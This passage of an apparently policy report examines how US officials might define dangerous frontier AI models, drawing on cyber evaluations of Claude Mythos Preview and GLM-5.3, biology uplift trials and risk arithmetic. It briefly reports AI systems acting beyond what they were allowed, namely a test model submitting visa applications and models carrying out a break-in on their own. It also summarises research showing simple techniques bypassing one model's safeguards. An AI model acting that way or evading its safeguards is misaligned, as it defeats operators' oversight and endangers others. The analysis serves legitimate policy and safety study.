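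In a question that applied directly to the events of June, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated way around a model's safeguards from a weakness the developer could repair, and from a capability that created unacceptable risk. The classified threshold would help only with the last of these. Finding a way around a model's safeguards does not change its hacking ability, but may let more people use it.

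The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the June 12 order. This is weak evidence, since a share price can rise for many reasons. Their concern about customers is more persuasive, because a hospital that builds its security around an American model has to consider what it will do if it suddenly loses access.

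### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system that is "'voluntary' in name only". The center says several government actions together created this system: restricting one company's models after release, approving another company's launch and keeping its standards secret. Transformer calls the June action "arbitrary" because no agreed threshold or formal test preceded it and officials intervened after customers had begun to rely on the models. Both accept that the government may need some power over dangerous releases.

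The center sees a stark contradiction between the June 12 letter and the order's disavowal of licensing, but the legal conflict is smaller. The order states only that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, and another provision leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The department used export law instead. But a developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review will care more about what happens to companies that refuse than about which statute officials use.

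Officials can reply that no definition would have anticipated the problem. They learned of a specific weakness in models already in use, and they believed hackers or foreign spies could exploit it. Waiting for the August threshold would have left the models available for weeks. Congress had not passed a law for this situation, so officials used the powers they had. Mayer Brown notes that doing so did not prevent them from writing more precise controls later. The senators, who criticised the process, also wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge.

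Even with a better definition, officials would have had to decide whether the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards justified withdrawing the model, limiting who could use it or giving Anthropic a week to fix it. The definition in the 2023 order, for example, ignores safeguards. If Fable 5 met its conditions, the model would have been covered from the day of its release, and discovering the weakness would not have changed its classification.

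The need for speed therefore justifies letting officials act before every criterion is settled, but not months of secrecy afterwards. Just Security suggests that the department could have published guidance on the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models were likely to face the same restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials had identified the technical features that concerned them, they could place those features in a temporary category of the export control list. Every developer could then see what would trigger a license requirement.

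The center's proposal would let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act have some of these features. Neither proposal requires Congress to predict the next danger in detail. But the FRONTIER Act would let officials use the emergency power only against models above the compute threshold, so they might still have to improvise if the danger came from Model B.

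Published criteria would also help the public judge officials' motives. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply-chain risk. Just Security reports speculation that the company was targeted for that reason. Officials could also have been responding honestly to a security warning. If they had published a standard and applied it to every developer with comparable models, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic received unusual treatment.

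The choice of trusted partners raises a similar concern. The center imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee for early access before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. Without public criteria, though, neither a rejected organisation nor the officials could easily show whether favouritism had played a part.

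### The September accord and the task force

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Earlier that day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

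The accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up internal controls, a team to run them, an independent auditor and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) that companies should pay particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The accord covers a wider range of dangers than the June order, and would include a model with Model B's skill if a large laboratory built it. The university or small company that built Model B has not signed it.

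Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. The accord's text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

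The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and write safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects them to form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he warns that nobody will trust six companies to decide what safety means and then judge their own work. He proposes that a national laboratory or federally funded research centre help choose what to measure, and that civil society groups suggest harms to consider, such as dangers to children and breaches of privacy. His proposal would restore some of the breadth that the June order gave up, but these broader harms are difficult to measure.

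On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force also has to reconcile sharply divided factions in the Cabinet.

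The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it commissioned a study of three areas of risk from the president's science advisers:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

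The study therefore covers two areas that the order's threshold leaves out. It still doesn't cover economic harm, except where that harm results from one of these dangers.

According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, but they warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which laboratories can alert the government to breaches, hacks and ways around their models' safeguards. This could give officials earlier notice of a problem like the one in June. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A test of hacking ability would not necessarily have predicted that behaviour.

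On December 3, the task force's leaders and AI company executives agreed on deadlines for four of the main goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites a Semafor report that companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

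## Measuring security impact in advance: Claude Mythos and hacking

The classified threshold in the June executive order is useful only if a model's hacking ability predicts the harm people will do with it. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose announcement led to the order, allows a partial check. Anthropic predicted severe harm if such abilities spread, outside groups soon tested the model, and there is now some evidence of what followed.

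### What Anthropic claimed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers, in a few weeks. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

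Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. It put the current cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but did not estimate how much models like Mythos would add. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS urged officials to treat the model and the wider trend as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

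Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it first wanted better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, it announced that members would move into a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals.

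The announcement caught much of the US government unprepared. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a hastily formed White House task force and an impromptu meeting between bank chief executives, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to the model weeks later.

### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

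Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way.

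In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025, AISI had estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a single jump.

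AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears not to have published an evaluation of Mythos Preview. In July, the two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. CAISI (2026) compared the results with those of the strongest American models and of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

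| Model | Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest American models, as of July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |

The joint test also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models were able to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

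### Epoch AI's review

By June, people were arguing over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the danger, said he was "50/50" on the question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gave the most systematic answer. It collected the public evidence and separated two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had presented together. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a way to crash a program, steal data or take control.

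For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even a three-month lead for Mythos Preview would be a real jump, but the width of the interval would matter to an official setting a threshold.

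Epoch AI found two reasons why some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. First, people were using the name Mythos Preview for both an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Second, several older benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning the best models already scored about as high as the tests allowed. The difference between the models became clear only on newer, harder tests. A legal threshold based on one of the older tests would have treated them as equals.

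Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws organisations had reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

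Curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. One well-audited library can't settle whether Mythos Preview is better than those tools, since there may have been few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which save human experts time.

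### From a test score to damage

AISI's test range had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The risk implied by a success rate of 3 in 10 therefore depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97 percent. If the first failure alerts a security team that locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 percent. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The risk therefore depends on the target as well as the score, and a small clinic may resemble the test range far more than a defence ministry does.

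Results also depend on the tester's budget. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders would have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. A large bank could perhaps afford that, but a rural water utility probably couldn't. Tools also affect results, as they do for Model C, the invented system of agents.

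A benchmark's rules can change what its score means. ExploitBench leaves a browser's standard protections on, while ExploitGym turns them off. Models can also pass in ways the designers did not intend. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a benchmark on which 36.4 to 83.1 percent of successes used the intended flaw, depending on the model. This makes the score a poor measure of skill at exploiting that flaw, although a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

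Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, ranked differently against its competitors depending on the test. In August, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, so the lead there means little. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models.

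With the same model and budget, an attack can succeed against one target and fail against another. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 play an unsophisticated hacker attacking web browsers. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, so that merely visiting a web page let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preparation and early experiments. The researchers spent around $100,000 on computing for similar attacks on Chrome, which failed, but they warned that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

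A capability score also leaves out safeguards. CAISI and AISI switched off the safeguards on American closed models to measure the most they could do, but the public uses them with safeguards on. Two models with the same score could therefore give criminals very different amounts of help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. For closed models, the score is a better guide to what thieves could do with stolen weights than to what ordinary customers can do.

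#### Defenders use the same skill

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models had done the equivalent of a year of its penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in under three weeks. Epoch AI warns against treating such reports as neutral, because both companies were Glasswing partners and received free credits.

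Repairs can also help attackers for a time. When developers publish a fix, anyone can study it to work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until they install the update. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox used this interval, called the patch gap. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes and 21 for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks from each set. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours. How quickly companies distribute their repairs therefore partly determines whether defenders or attackers gain more from such a model, and no test of the model can measure that speed.

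### How quickly the ability spread

Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview because it held the only copy of the weights. Two groups have estimated how long such control lasts before open-weight models catch up.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a model released four months earlier on short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI was less confident in the network result because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also warned that the figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

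In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened since July, because the two groups used different tests on different models.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least some tests of exploit development. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. It released the weights in August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

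Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. But CAISI, in its own assessment published 12 days earlier, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

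Anthropic's prediction that the ability would soon spread was therefore largely right. A threshold that covered Mythos Preview in April would have given officials a few months to restrict access and help defenders prepare. It could not have kept the ability from criminals for much longer, because American officials had no control over the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and nobody can recall them.

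### Attacks and repairs since April

The prediction of severe harm is much harder to check. Hackers were interested in these models by June, when a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Sceptics had similarly pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe.

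This is good evidence against an immediate and obvious disaster, but weak evidence against a gradual rise in attacks. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not discover or disclose a break-in for months. A hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI model wrote the code they find. So even a large increase in AI-assisted attacks could be hard to trace to any one model.

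One known break-in, by OpenAI's models in July, had no human attacker, whereas the warnings about Mythos Preview had mostly concerned malicious people.

The evidence on repairs is much better. Anthropic reported in June that its first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though that figure doesn't measure how many were fixed. Mozilla also published figures for repairs, and it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Extra effort probably accounts for some of the increase, as it may for the rise in reported flaws that Epoch AI measured. The number of bugs fixed also doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the bugs.

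Project Glasswing also makes the original prediction harder to judge. If the partners repaired flaws that criminals would otherwise have used, the warning helped prevent the predicted harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 are imperfect comparisons, because GPT-5.5 was weaker and defenders had almost five months to prepare for GLM-5.3.

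Under a definition based on recorded harm, officials would have had little reason to cover Mythos Preview, since its best-documented effect so far is a large number of repaired flaws. A definition based on tests of exploit development could have covered it from the start.

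## Measuring public health impact in advance: trials of AI help in biology

Evaluators can measure hacking ability by letting a model attack a simulated network. They cannot let a volunteer make a biological weapon, so they set safer laboratory tasks that need similar skills, or ask for written plans and answers. They also need human participants, because a common fear is that AI will help untrained people do what only experts can do now. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves on what people can do with their existing resources.

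### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with little training and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups attempt the same tasks using the internet, but only one can also use an AI model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

Suppose 20 of 100 people with AI complete a task, and 10 of 100 without it. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but luck could explain part of the gap. Researchers therefore report a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Here, the interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 1 to 4. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so even with 200 people in the trial, researchers could barely distinguish a doubling from no effect.

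The result also depends on what the control group can use. A paper led by the research organisation RAND, whose abstract is reproduced in Signature Science (2026), defines uplift "relative to a status quo", and laws differ on what the status quo includes. California's SB 53 compares a model with textbooks but not with older chatbots, so it fits a control group with only the internet. NTIA's marginal-risk approach would require a control group that could also use older AI models. Model A, the large general-purpose model that is no better at hazardous tasks than older public ones, could show clear uplift over the first control group but none over the second.

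### The studies of 2024

Two early studies tested whether AI helps people make written plans for biological attacks. For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of researchers play attackers and write plans. Eleven teams could use the internet and one of two AI models from summer 2023, while four had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts in biology and security scored the plans, and there was no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. The control group had only four teams, so one unusually good team could have moved its average a long way. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI.

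OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. They worked alone on five written tasks, and half of each group could use GPT-4. With GPT-4, average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more partly because they had a special version that answered hazardous questions directly.

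OpenAI also had to decide what score would make an answer concerning. It chose 8 out of 10 and considered other thresholds, but concluded that the field needed research on how large an effect would be meaningful. Officials applying the phrase "serious risk" also have to decide how large an effect is meaningful.

Walsh (2024) warned in March that both studies were too limited to be conclusive. Four months later, NTIA's *Public Safety*, a section of its report on open weights, stated that no current model offered uplift over information on the internet. The two studies could not support such a firm statement, because finding no significant difference in a small trial does not show that there is none. NTIA also noted, more defensibly, that information might not be the main barrier, since making a weapon also takes equipment and practical skill.

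### Developers' own trials

By 2025, the results of written trials were different. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet.

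Anthropic's trial groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trials for the six other developers it compared, so there was little to check Anthropic's results against.

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no sign of uplift, but all the participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well. This suggested that practical skill might be a weaker barrier than many people thought. The trial was too small to settle the question, and Anthropic helped sponsor a much larger one.

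### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran that trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instructor or written procedure. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

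The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect on it or more than doubling it.

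The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The respondents forecast success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

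Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is useful evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weaker evidence for a small effect, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

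### The computer-based trial

A second study, also published in February 2026, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight tests. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it.

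The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The study was also only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability but less reliably for differences between questions. A few participants found some of the test questions online.

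These flaws probably do not account for a fourfold difference. The study also suggests that the novices used the models poorly, because the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Why the written and practical results disagree

The computer-based study's interval starts at 2.63, just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's pooled interval. The two ratios measure different things, so the results don't formally contradict each other. But an official who saw only the computer-based results would think the models far more useful to an untrained attacker than would an official who saw only the laboratory results.

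One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by watching and doing. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices may also miss wrong answers or not know what to ask next. Forty percent of participants with AI access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at the cell culture task, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

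Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyzed the trial using participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One laboratory task began with planning on a computer, where a chatbot should have been especially useful. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as getting an important part of the planning right, but the reanalysis found that only 29 ended up using a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 percent of the original 56 but 41 percent of those with a workable plan.

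The reanalysis weakens the argument that the need for practical skill will hold novices back however good the models become, although some participants with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway. It also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025.

### Results that are out of date when they appear

The models in the laboratory trial were already old when the results came out in February 2026. One of the trial's organisers counted four new leading models launched during the trial, in a post published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work. Developers usually release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it. An eight-week trial would take longer than the 21 days of government access in Senator Warner's bill or the 30 days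 in the June 2026 executive order.

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial found more danger than expected, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use, though this would not work for open-weight models. The quicker tests need replacing as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of their tasks no longer gave useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

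Anthropic's later trials suggest continued progress. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, includes two uplift trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that in one trial, plans by people using the model contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average for the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, so the number does not fall with every release. In the other trial, graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

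Trials with novices can also miss dangers from specialised tools. Model B, the small biology model that would have crossed the 2023 order's lower compute threshold for biological models, might be useless to a novice but very useful to a trained biologist. A trial with experts could detect this, but according to METR's post, such trials would probably be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

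### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires such safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. The safeguards included filters that check questions and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 measures to protect the model's weights.

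OpenAI took a similar precautionary approach later that year. In June, Fortune (2025) had reported that the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework.

This "cannot rule out" rule reverses the usual burden of proof. The 2023 executive order and Warner's bill both refer to tasks that "pose a serious risk", without specifying who has to prove it or how certain they must be. Suppose officials had used the laboratory trial to decide whether AI at least doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. The results would not have proved an increase that large, but they would not have ruled it out either, because the interval extends to 2.62. The models would therefore have been covered only if developers, rather than officials, had the burden of proof.

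The choice also affects which trials companies want to run. A company that must add safeguards only after proof of danger benefits from a small trial, which will probably find nothing significant. Requiring safeguards until the company rules danger out gives it a reason to pay for a larger and better trial.

A strict version of the second rule would cover almost every model, since no trial can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm. It might cover even Model A until its developer had paid for a trial. Legislators could narrow the rule by specifying an effect size and a confidence level. For example, a developer might have to show with 95 percent confidence that its model does not double novices' success at named tasks. Legislators would still have to choose the tasks, and could not be sure how well success at those tasks predicted an attack.

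Anthropic could also be more cautious than a legislature because it could easily reverse its decision. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, whereas a company bound by a statute would need an official's agreement to remove them.

The "cannot rule out" rule gets harder to apply as models approach a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it was below the threshold for help with new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a law used this rule, officials would have to decide how much doubt would put a model over the threshold.

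### From uplift to expected deaths

Uplift is only one part of the risk. A simple estimate of the harm multiplies three numbers:

Expected extra deaths a year = number of people attempting harm × change in each person's chance of success × deaths if successful

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year attempt an attack with a model's help, the model raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model would then add 100 expected deaths a year (10 × 0.001 × 10,000).

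| Figures used | People attempting harm | Change in chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ten times as many people | 100 | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times the change in chance | 10 | 1 point | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many deaths | 10 | 0.1 points | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| All three ten times higher | 100 | 1 point | 100,000 | 100,000 |
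| All three ten times lower | 1 | 0.01 points | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Making any one input ten times lower reduces the estimate to 10 deaths a year. If all three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate is a million times the lowest. A law covering models expected to cause more than 50 deaths a year would include this model on the starting figures, but correcting an error in a single input could exclude it.

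On the starting figures, the model adds roughly a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but in most years the model would add none. Officials could therefore learn little from years without an attack about whether the estimate was right.

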